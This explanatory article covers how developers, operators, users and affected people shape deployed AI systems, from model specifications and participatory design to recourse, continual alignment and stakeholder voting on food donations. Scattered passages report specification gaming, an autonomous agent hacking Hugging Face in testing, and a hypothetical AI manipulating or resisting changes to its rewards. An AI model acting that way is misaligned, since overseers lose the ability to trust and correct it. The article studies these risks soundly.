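# How Stakeholders Shape Deployed AI Systems Through Transparency, Control and Recourse

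## How an AI system's behaviour is set and where people can take part

Alignment, in research on artificial intelligence (AI), is the match between what an AI system does and what the relevant people intend or value. Much of the difficulty is deciding who the relevant people are. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe the value alignment problem as making a system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. They studied recommender systems, which select and rank items such as posts or videos for each user. They thought a single principal was not enough for these systems and wanted recommendations to suit users, designers and society as a whole, whose aims often differ.

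A stakeholder is anyone who uses an AI system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) includes users, content producers, the platform itself and people who never use the system among a recommender's stakeholders. It uses a deliberately loose definition of values from the design literature: "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

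A deployed system is an AI system in real use, including its model, settings, filters and interface. In ChatGPT, the model produces the text, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the things that shape what a user experiences. A complaint that "the AI" treated someone badly could be about any of these parts, and different people control them. So anyone who wants a say in the system's behaviour first has to find out which part produced it and who can change that part. This work may never end, since some researchers hold that alignment is never finished.

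### The layers that fix what a system does

A model learns statistical patterns from training data, which may be text, images or other records. The developer chooses this data, and the people who produced it rarely have any say in how it is used, although much of what the model can do comes from their work. A recommender's training data consists largely of records of what users click and watch, so users continually influence the system without making any decisions about it.

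Developers then pay people to label examples or judge a model's outputs, and they adjust the model towards the outputs these raters prefer. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers describe these workers as "data labor" or "human infrastructure". Raters affect the result, but the developer hires them and writes the questions they answer. The method also leaves the model's values hard to inspect. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first presented a written constitution in May 2023, it contrasted the explicit values in such a document with values that large-scale feedback sets implicitly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that written values are easier to understand and adjust.

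Such a document is a behaviour specification, a developer's written account of how its model should act. Anthropic now uses a much longer text, published in January 2026 under the same title. According to the preface of *Claude's Constitution*, one employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of the text, with large contributions from a few colleagues and some from Claude models. OpenAI drafts its Model Spec more collectively. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and OpenAI requires approval from people across several departments. Outsiders can send feedback, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company adopted some changes after a survey of more than 1,000 people. Both companies make the final decisions internally.

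A specification also settles whose instructions win when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every rule and every request one of five levels of authority, in descending order:

| Level | Who issues it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages it inserts | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
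| Developer | Those who build applications on the model; OpenAI also writes some defaults here | Root and system rules; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| User | People who use the application; OpenAI also writes some defaults here | Any higher level; users and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, through the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication from context |

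A default is what a system does when nobody has asked for anything different. A user's request to be made fun of normally overrides the default against abuse, but a hard rule overrides a request for help with a bomb. OpenAI rewrote much of its Model Spec in October 2026. The AI commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially the same. However, the rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside.

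Neither specification guarantees behaviour. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead. It concedes that training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or produce the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. The Spec therefore helps readers tell an error from an intended policy, but they have to observe the running system to learn how it behaves.

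Many people use a model through another company's product, such as an airline's help page or a tutoring app. That company, which Anthropic calls an "operator" and OpenAI calls a "developer", adds its own instructions, usually in text placed before the conversation. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that instructs Claude not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. Claude should follow the instruction as a new employee would, assuming that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and should tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. Within limits that Anthropic sets, operators can loosen or tighten Claude's defaults and widen or narrow what users may change, but they cannot remove certain protections for users.

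The customer may never see the airline's instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of such messages and that their goals may differ from the developer's. It still gives developers wide latitude, reasoning that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. That reasoning fits a shopper who can go to another website much better than a job applicant or a benefits claimant, who didn't choose the software. Developers can also change these instructions quickly and without users seeing the change. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats Anthropic's decision to publish the prompts for its own products as an exception among AI companies.

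Users add the last layer of instructions: they can ask for a different tone, store standing preferences or correct the system as they go. OpenAI lets the model adapt its style to context but requires an explicit instruction before it departs from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, so that the change stays visible to the person who made it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the October 2026 version of OpenAI's guidelines, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may consider their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours if it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

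Filters are separate software that works alongside the model. They may screen a request or an answer, and on a video platform they remove ineligible items before ranking begins. The company that runs the service normally decides what the filters catch and which settings users get.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own summary, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work under both sets of constraints. This chain does not include people who are affected but are not users. Anthropic does mention them, and separates principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account, such as the other party to a conversation that Claude is translating.

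### Participatory design and value sensitive design

The idea that people should help design the technology they live with is older than these AI systems. In the 1970s, researchers in Norway worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union to find ways for employees to influence the computer applications arriving in their workplaces. In the 1980s, the Scandinavian Utopia project developed methods that let workers judge a design through hands-on experience, and the Florence project worked with nurses to give them a say in hospital computing. The researchers thought that some conflicts of interest in an organisation were permanent, rather than misunderstandings that better communication would clear up, and that workers therefore needed resources of their own.

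Participatory design, the practice of designing a system together with the people who will use it or live with its effects, grew out of these projects. Delgado and colleagues contrast it with user-centred design, the industry standard, in which designers ask end users about their needs and later have them try out the result. In participatory design, designers and non-experts meet in workshops, tell stories about the work, act out roles and build prototypes together. Because the approach comes from labour organising, it also has the openly political aim of evening out power between designers and everyone else. Projects differ greatly in how far they pursue that aim, and so in how much authority participants hold.

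In the early projects, it was clear who worked in the plant or on the ward, and in the Norwegian case a union already represented them. The makers of public AI systems such as video platforms and chatbots lack this advantage, because these systems have no comparable membership and affect many people who have never used them.

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. The direct stakeholders of a hospital records system include the nurses and doctors who enter data, while patients are indirect stakeholders if the system holds their records but they never use it. A design team using the method alternates between three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work,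 the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, including conflicts among those values. In empirical work, it studies what stakeholders need and do through interviews, surveys or observation. In technical work, it examines how existing technology supports or obstructs the values, or builds something that supports them better.

The method widened the range of people whose interests are considered, but it does not by itself give them any power to decide. A team could carry out all three investigations conscientiously and still make every choice alone. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method defines values so broadly that it risks treating whatever stakeholders prefer as a moral value. This objection applies with some force to recommender systems, because clicks are the easiest preference to record.

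### Clickbait and the repair of recommender systems

Many early recommender systems ranked items by how likely a user was to click on them. This rewarded clickbait, which uses attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. As users were shown more of it, they often got less of what they wanted. Stray and colleagues reviewed how large platforms had dealt with this and similar problems in the years up to 2020, and found that the platforms had repeatedly followed the same sequence of steps.

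In the first step, identification, designers notice a bad outcome and form a concept of it. Here they saw that misleading titles were drawing people in for a few seconds at a time, and defined clickbait.

They then operationalise the concept, which means turning it into something a computer can measure. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the list of recommendations. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. These simple measures missed too much, so companies including Facebook and Flipboard had people label examples of clickbait and used the labels to train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The classifiers worked better, which Stray and colleagues attribute to the greater amount of human judgment that went into them and to models flexible enough to use it.

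The last step is adjustment, where the team changes the recommender to show less of what it measured, in this case clickbait. The team can include reducing clickbait among the system's training objectives. It can also measure clickbait in new versions and favour those that show less. Or it can remove clickbait or move it down as the feed loads.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this worked for clickbait and a number of other problems. They call it reactive because designers addressed problems one at a time, often after the harm had spread, and because fixing one problem could cause another. A company that stops optimising for clicks and optimises for time spent in the app may get less clickbait but more compulsive use, which is harder to measure. Each round of research, labelling and training took months if not years, while the platforms served billions of people in millions of communities.

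Their other complaint is that if every repair begins when a designer notices a problem, problems that affect designers and their friends get attention first, and the designers' moral views decide what counts as a problem. This part of the argument rests more on the structure of the process than on data; the paper contains no count of the problems that designers overlooked. There was also little evidence about results. Facebook changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for well-being, but when the paper appeared, the company had published nothing on whether well-being improved.

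The paper predates chatbots, but parts of the pattern have lasted. OpenAI names public complaints and failures among the usual reasons for revising its Model Spec. It also writes rules for new kinds of product, such as autonomous agents, so it does not only react to problems.

Stray and colleagues proposed that users take part at three points, instead of leaving designers to react to problems after they appear. The first is the initial design. They cited a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped decide how its matching system should trade efficiency against equity. The second is routine operation, where users would have more control over what the system does. They observed that the most troubling side effects came from feeds that scroll endlessly or play the next video automatically, and that many of the problems eased when people stated what they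 wanted, as they do in a search engine. The third is escalation, because people need good ways to report a new problem to someone who can act on it, so that finding problems no longer depends on what designers happen to see.

The proposal refers to users, but the paper also covers other people affected by a system. For example, driving directions can send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood, affecting residents who did not request them. Stray and colleagues left open how to identify stakeholders, involve them and settle their competing demands.

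### Transparency, control and recourse in a video feed

Once a system is running, people can influence it through transparency, user control or recourse. These are easy to confuse because platforms often put them on the same screen. Suppose a cook posts short recipe videos on a platform and also watches videos there. In one week, dieting videos take over the cook's feed, and the platform's classifier wrongly labels the cook's own videos as clickbait, so they almost disappear from other people's feeds.

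Transparency means making a system's rules, reasons, conduct or changes visible to people outside the developer. In the cook's case, a line under each dieting video might explain that it appeared because the cook had watched one about salads. A notice might also state that the cook's channel now has the clickbait label and give the rule behind it. This information would help the cook understand both problems but would not fix them.

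User control is a user's ability to change how a system treats them while it runs. A working setting that blocks dieting videos would fix the cook's feed. In their 2022 survey of the field, Stray and colleagues warn that users can feel in control without being in control, since a control that does nothing may still leave them more satisfied. Even a working setting would not help the cook's channel, because the harm to it occurs in other people's feeds.

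For the channel, the cook needs recourse, which is any way for an affected person to get a harmful or mistaken outcome changed. An appeal would count only if someone who can remove the label reviews it. The appeal also depends on the notice, because without it the cook would see only falling views and might blame the recipes. If the reviewer agrees, the videos return to other people's feeds, but the classifier stays the same and may make the same mistake about another cook.

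## The argument that alignment is a continuing process

In much research on alignment, developers decide which values a model should have, train the model on them and then release it. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, think this leaves out most of the work of alignment. They describe alignment as something users and systems keep producing together while the system is in use. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and also defined value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. They proposed their own definition because they found that existing ones varied widely and were often shallow. Their review stops at November 2023, relies on one person's coding and favours papers on implementation over papers on governance, so it offers little guidance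 on who should run the process.

The argument for the process view has four premises, which different researchers have defended separately:

1. No specification covers every case.
2. Some values become clear only when people use a system.
3. Some disputes about a system's behaviour have no technical answer.
4. Models, their uses and social norms change after release.

If these four premises are true, people will have to keep revising what a system does for as long as it runs. Supporters of the process view usually also want stakeholders to do some of the revising, but that does not follow from the premises alone.

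### Why no specification covers every case

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation so that training can favour high-scoring actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this function with a contract. A complete employment contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation, so the worker would never gain by doing something the employer didn't want. Economists and legal scholars have known for decades that people can rarely, if ever, write such a contract. The parties cannot imagine every situation, drafting costs money, and courts cannot check some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

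AI designers have similar problems. They overlook side effects, decide that more engineering would cost too much, or want behaviour that no known method can teach. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mismatches "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

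Adding more rules can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may neglect the courtesies that keep traffic moving, because courtesy is much harder to measure than speed.

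These examples involve simple scores. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that language models have not solved the problem and can make it worse, even though models trained on vast amounts of human writing might be expected to understand what people mean. They collected 26 anecdotes from AI researchers about surprising behaviour, some of which was useful and some of which met the letter of a goal but missed its point. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such failures still happen but not how often.

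Written rules also have gaps. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, who work out the full meaning of a rule by applying it case by case. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that anyone who makes rules for the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Better forecasting would reduce the ignorance, but some indeterminacy would remain because people often have no settled aim for a situation they have never had to think about.

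Incomplete contracts work because outside institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for every box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows without looking it up that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

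Designers could not fix this by programming in a community's norms, because the norms vary too much with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want AI that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They want it to be able to read a community's set of norms, "whatever its content".

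Their analysis supports the premise but suggests a remedy other than continual revision by stakeholders. If a model fills gaps well by itself, people have fewer reasons to reopen its rules. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to thezvi, the October 2026 Model Spec says more about how the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and tells it to check when the person might not stand by the request on reflection. But a model can predict a community's judgment only if the community has one. Where a use is new or people disagree, someone still has to form that judgment.

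### Values that become clear in use

People may also fail to specify what they value because they have not noticed it yet. Arzberger and colleagues studied how this happens among 12 people who used language models as research assistants. They recruited the participants through their own academic networks, from disciplines including engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. The group included both novices and experts in the technology.

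Two weeks before the workshops, the participants received a form to record "misalignments", broadly defined as moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had wanted, what the model produced, what they did about it and the outcome. Each then joined one of four workshops of about three hours, where they discussed why the incidents had mattered, named the values at stake and designed ways for users to respond.

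Many of the incidents were plain errors. Models invented authors, misquoted texts and supplied links to sources that didn't exist. ChatGPT gave one participant code fixes that it described as bulletproof but that didn't work. Other incidents were less clear-cut. A participant who asked in broad terms for publications on movements against slavery got mostly American material. When another asked how a study should handle distress among its participants, the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis was inconsistent with research on lived experience. A few participants reported good results and credited their careful prompting.

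In discussion, the participants often named research integrity and reliability as the values at risk. They also named nuance, intellectual humility, care for people and sustainability, and one group saw a trade-off between reliability and sustainability. Arzberger and colleagues observed that people rarely brought up values directly, and instead revealed them when something broke down or felt wrong.

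This is modest evidence for the premise. People know they want real references before they use a chatbot, and a developer could write that rule before release. The answers about slavery and distress support the premise better, because a researcher might not think about geographical coverage, or about a model encouraging a riskier study, until such an answer appears. However, the workshops asked participants to look for a value behind each bad response, which made them likely to find one. No comparison group listed its values in advance, so it is hard to tell which values became clear through use. The 12 participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the study can show that an experience occurs but not how common it is. Arzberger and colleagues call the study exploratory and report that participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value, or a value to a design.

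The designs varied. One participant wanted a world map showing where the material behind an answer came from, with a compass for shifting its focus. Another wanted daily limits on use and a shared library of good prompts. Some groups treated not using the model as a reasonable response. The researchers drew four possible roles for users from these ideas: adjusting the model, making sense of it, setting boundaries on its use and looking after shared norms.

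Not every participant wanted a role in alignment. One had no interest in learning prompting techniques, and another spent longer prompting for a figure than drawing it would have taken. If alignment is a continuing process, someone has to keep doing the work, and users may lack the time or inclination. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want participation to be optional, and they insist that user participation does not relieve developers of responsibility for the harms and defaults in their systems.

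### Disputes without a technical answer

In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face recognition software, by comparing photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that police should not use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score at which the software reports a match, lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious task.

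Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to show that people can agree about how a system behaves and still disagree about whether it is safe. Amazon judged the software by its design specifications and customer agreements. The ACLU judged it by what a mistake could do to someone who had never agreed to anything, and considered it unacceptable to correct mistakes afterwards.

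A further test could resolve part of this dispute by measuring how many false matches remain at the recommended threshold, but no test could determine how many a police force may accept, or whether the force should search faces this way at all.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) developed the argument in a longer version of the paper. They trace such disputes to vagueness, which philosophers often illustrate with a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, at what point does it stop being a heap? "Safe" is vague in a similar way. The paper connects three philosophical accounts of vagueness with three kinds of feedback that AI researchers and critics favour, and finds each incomplete:

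| Account of vagueness | What it holds about the heap | Feedback it favours for AI | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact boundary exists, even if nobody knows where | Learning preferences from people's behaviour | Some behaviour is hard to observe, and observing it may require surveillance |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Even complete knowledge of the world would not settle the boundary | Refusing the system | Refusal may not lead to a fairer alternative |
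| Semantic indeterminism | Each community draws its own boundary through its use of the word | Measuring and correcting unequal outcomes | People mean different things by fairness, and someone still has to choose |

Dobbe and colleagues prefer an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they are similarly important but so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal either. More measurement won't settle the choice between them, so people have to commit to one. Chang had a single person in mind. When a group has to choose, the choice becomes political because its members have different interests and unequal power.

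Dobbe and colleagues therefore ask developers to open channels for dissent throughout development, as they decide what problem to solve, what the model can represent, what it should optimise and how it will fit into its surroundings. Dissent here means feedback that challenges the basis of an agreement, such as an objection to using face recognition at all, rather than a request for better accuracy. Once a system is running, stakeholders should be able to leave without penalty (exit) and have their proposals considered (voice). Dobbe and colleagues think voice matters more as leaving becomes harder, which they believe has happened with social media.

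The paper is conceptual and does not test whether channels for dissent lead to better decisions. Someone who believes that every moral question has a correct answer could also challenge its account of vagueness, but could still accept the premise in practice. As long as nobody can demonstrate the correct answer, people will go on disagreeing, and better engineering won't resolve their disagreement.

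The premise alone is not a reason to revisit a choice after making it. A legislature could debate face recognition once, vote and move on. Dobbe and colleagues quote the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who thought that social problems are only ever "re-solved—over and over again". This is largely because circumstances change.

### What changes after release

This is the easiest of the four premises to accept, because developers keep changing their models and the rules for them. Infobae reports that OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 followed a version dated 18 August, only ten weeks earlier. The August version had added clarifications about conversations with teenagers and a section on what the model can and cannot do. OpenAI expects to keep improving both the text and the models through research, real use and public comments.

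Uses change too. Amazon designed Rekognition with common commercial tasks in mind, but its dispute with the ACLU was about policing. Norms about the technology also changed, and by 2019 a handful of American cities had banned their own agencies from using face recognition. A specification that suited the original product would have been little help with either development.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts helps explain why a sensible plan can include revision. Two parties who expect to learn something important later may do better to leave a term open than to fix it while they know little. A developer may leave room for revision for the same reason.

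McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous agents may influence how human values develop, which is a more troubling kind of change. If a recommender system gradually leads its users to prefer angrier videos, a later survey may find that they are happy with them. A system revised to fit the survey would then match users' values more closely, partly because the old system had shaped those values. Anyone who revises a system to match people's values therefore also has to ask how those values formed.

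### Why stakeholders should take part

The premises make a good case for revising AI systems continually, but they don't establish who should do it. A judge can fill a gap in a contract without consulting others whom it affects. Similarly, a regulator, a panel of experts or a developer's own staff could revise a behaviour specification every month without involving anyone else. The case for involving stakeholders needs a further premise, and there are two main candidates.

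Stakeholders know things that developers do not. The participant who asked about distress knew enough about research with vulnerable people to see what was wrong with the model's advice. The developer of a general-purpose system could hardly employ someone with the right experience for every such conversation. Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent stops a majority or a powerful party from simply imposing its policy and so keeps decisions open to experiment and correction.

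This is a good reason to listen to stakeholders, but a weaker reason to give them power. A company could learn most of what they know from surveys, complaints and studies of real use, and still make every decision itself. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and a company can pursue that aim without giving up any authority. The argument from knowledge also favours some stakeholders over others, since a nurse who works with a system every day has more to report than someone it affects once.

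The other possibility is that stakeholders are owed a say, regardless of what they know. Waymo regularly published safety reports on its self-driving cars, but some residents of Phoenix, where it was testing them, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. Better safety figures would not have resolved their complaint, because they objected to having no choice.

Moral disagreement strengthens this argument. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first establishing which morality is true. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the related point, drawn from economics, that any coherent ranking of what is good for a society requires collective judgments about values, so any system will be misaligned with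 some people's values. Those people have more reason to accept the result if they had a fair chance to influence it. However, a fair procedure need not involve them directly. Designers could try to imagine what everyone would accept, or leave the choice to elected officials. Fairness requires direct participation only if people know their own interests better than others do, or if nobody can properly speak for them without asking.

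Economists have a third answer to who should decide, which gives stakeholders less say. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that someone needs authority over whatever a contract leaves out. Joint profit is highest when that authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect the profit most. For an AI model, that could easily be the developer. But joint profit counts only the gains of the parties to the contract. A person the police stop because of a false match is not a party to it, and the argument that people are owed a say is largely about people in that position.

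Even a formal right to decide can give stakeholders little control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. Stakeholders who vote on principles for a model they cannot inspect may have formal authority without real authority.

### Models that do not follow their rules

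A critic can accept all of this and still think that the process view starts in the wrong place, because better rules won't improve the behavior of a model that doesn't reliably follow its rules, however many people helped write them.

When OpenAI published its revised Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the text, the news outlet CNA reported. Some of that gap is to be expected because the models predate the text, but OpenAI also said it was exploring new training methods to help models learn the principles. According to CNA, the revision followed growing scrutiny of alignment after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

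Corrections can be incomplete as well as delayed, because training may produce the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations, as OpenAI concedes. Suppose users complain about how a model talks to grieving people, and the developer trains it to do better. The model might improve in conversations like those in the complaints but behave as before when the same issue comes up while it is drafting a letter. Each round of revision would then fix the cases people had noticed and miss similar ones elsewhere.

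Defenders of the process view have a partial reply. The process is meant to cover the deployed system as well as its written rules, so it includes finding out where the model departs from those rules. People who use a system in many settings are well placed to notice when a correction works in one setting but fails in another. A company can also change a filter, restrict a use or withdraw a product, and these remedies don't depend on how well training carries over to new situations.

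The reply does not remove the difficulty. Users can report that a model has failed, but they cannot ensure that it generalizes correctly from their reports, and some failures will happen where no user sees them. Continual participation can help decide what a model should do, but it relies on technical work to make the model do it.

### Correction, lasting harm and bad values

Revision also requires a system that lets people revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a powerful AI that predicts that people may rewrite its reward function. The change could look like a loss under its current rewards, so the system might withhold information or try to influence the rewriting. In human contracts, a party who would lose from a new agreement usually gets something in return for accepting it, and they suggest that advanced AI might need a similar "buyout". They describe earlier researchers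 as pessimistic about designing powerful systems that neither resist nor manipulate such changes. A system that is uncertain about what people want may be easier to correct because it has reason to value their input, but the results on this were mainly theoretical.

Developers have to build in a willingness to accept correction before the process can rely on it. This requirement counts against any version of the process view in which nothing about alignment is fixed in advance. Infobae reports that OpenAI's October revision added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. A more moderate version of the view is still tenable, in which the willingness to accept correction stays in place while other things change, much as a country amends its constitution under existing amendment rules. Its proponents still have to settle whose corrections the system should accept, because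 a model that anyone could rewrite would be easy to misuse.

Revising a deployed system can make false matches rarer, but it cannot undo harms such as a night someone has already spent in a cell. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the choice between releasing a system now and waiting for better information about what its rewards should be depends on the size and nature of the risks. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to resolve in advance any question that would prevent a system from operating successfully, and to leave other questions for stakeholders to work out later. They also want to keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists.

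Part of the alignment process can take place before release, when it is most useful against lasting harm. But people would then have to judge the gravest risks before they had any experience of the system, which is in tension with the claim that some values become clear only in use. Small trials can help with harms that appear early and on a small scale, but much less with harms that are rare or appear only once millions of people depend on a system.

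Finally, a process can work as intended and still lead to bad values. An AI that infers a community's norms, whatever they are, will infer cruel norms as accurately as kind ones. Stakeholders could vote for a system that treats an unpopular minority badly. Channels for dissent let the minority object, but they do not ensure that anyone will listen.

The usual protection is to prevent the process from changing some things, such as basic rights or the rules that OpenAI lets no developer or user override. People then have to defend those limits on moral grounds, since approval through the process is not enough to justify limits on it. Defenders of participation can fairly reply that developers who decide alone may also choose badly, and that the people harmed will find it harder to object.

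## Turning many people's judgments into rules

Stakeholders will often disagree, so a developer who wants to act on their views needs a way to turn many opinions into one rule. Aggregation means combining many people's judgments into one result, as elections do by counting votes. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation methods. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) lists it among the approaches to participation in AI, alongside participatory design and value sensitive design.

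Three projects have covered every step from choosing whom to ask to producing a new model or a revised rule. At a food charity, stakeholders built small models of their own preferences, which were used to vote on where each donation should go. Researchers at Anthropic and a partner organisation trained a language model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. OpenAI compared people's rankings of chatbot answers with its Model Spec, then changed some of the Spec's wording.

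### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, passes on surplus food from shops and canteens. A dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation for each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. This is the food delivery service that Stray and colleagues cited as an example of involving stakeholders in the initial design. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers tended to pick places they had used recently, and a fifth of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this.

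The charity wanted software to recommend recipients for donated food, which meant deciding how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient can mean passing over a needier one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked stakeholders to make that decision. Over a year, they worked with three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. The employees were all the staff who oversaw donation matching, and the others had answered an email from the charity.

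All but one of the participants were white, and none were clients of the pantries and shelters. The charity had no contact details for these clients, and the researchers thought the clients knew too little about the delivery process to judge its effects on everyone involved. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so the clients had no direct part in deciding how much their need should count.

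Each participant began with 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had recently received. From these choices, software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It assumed that people give every recipient a score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is a fact about the recipient, such as the local poverty rate, and each β is the weight that this person puts on it. The software also assumed that people usually choose the recipient with the higher score but sometimes don't, such as when they are torn or inattentive.

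Lee and colleagues then invited participants to write a scoring rule, for example by awarding points for high poverty or a short drive. Thirteen people made another 50 to 100 choices so that the software could update its estimate. The 15 remaining participants then saw graphs of the learned model and their written rule, without being told which was which, and chose the one closer to their own thinking. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule.

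In tests on 50 new choices per person, the learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of choices correctly, depending on the participant. The model that scored 56% did little better than a coin toss, although the same participant's written rule got 80% right.

How the researchers asked also affected what people seemed to believe. One employee thought of real deliveries when comparing pairs of recipients and favoured short journeys, but she favoured poor neighbourhoods when writing a rule. She chose the learned model because it fitted the daily work better, though she liked the written rule as a way of pushing herself beyond that work. Another participant kept his written rule even though it predicted 76% of his choices, compared with the learned model's 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

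When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a method called the Borda count. If there are m options, a ranking gives m − 1 points to the option in first place, m − 2 to the one in second place, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins. Suppose two voters rank a pantry, a shelter and an after-school club:

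| | First voter's order | Second voter's order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0 points) | 2 |
| Shelter | 2nd (1 point) | 1st (2 points) | 3 |
| Club | 3rd (0 points) | 2nd (1 point) | 1 |

The shelter wins because both voters find it at least fairly good, while the pantry is one voter's favourite and the other's last choice.

All but one of the participants also wanted the weight of each group's votes to depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They reasoned that the staff understood the whole operation, whereas donors had nothing more to do once the food left the building. Most of the donors agreed. Only three employees shared the staff's 46%, so each had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation.

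The dispatcher, not the vote, decides where the food goes. To make that choice, the dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring organisations and how each stakeholder group ranked them.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The dispatchers' choices scored 68, the algorithm's 42 and random choices 32. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of donations under the dispatchers and about 20% under the algorithm. The algorithm's donations also went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% compared with 18.3% for the dispatchers'. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the charity had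 worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

These results are good, but they come from a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. They are weaker evidence of what participation itself contributed, because Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one designed by experts alone. The dispatchers had been working partly from memory, so almost any formula that accounted for need and distance might have done better than they did.

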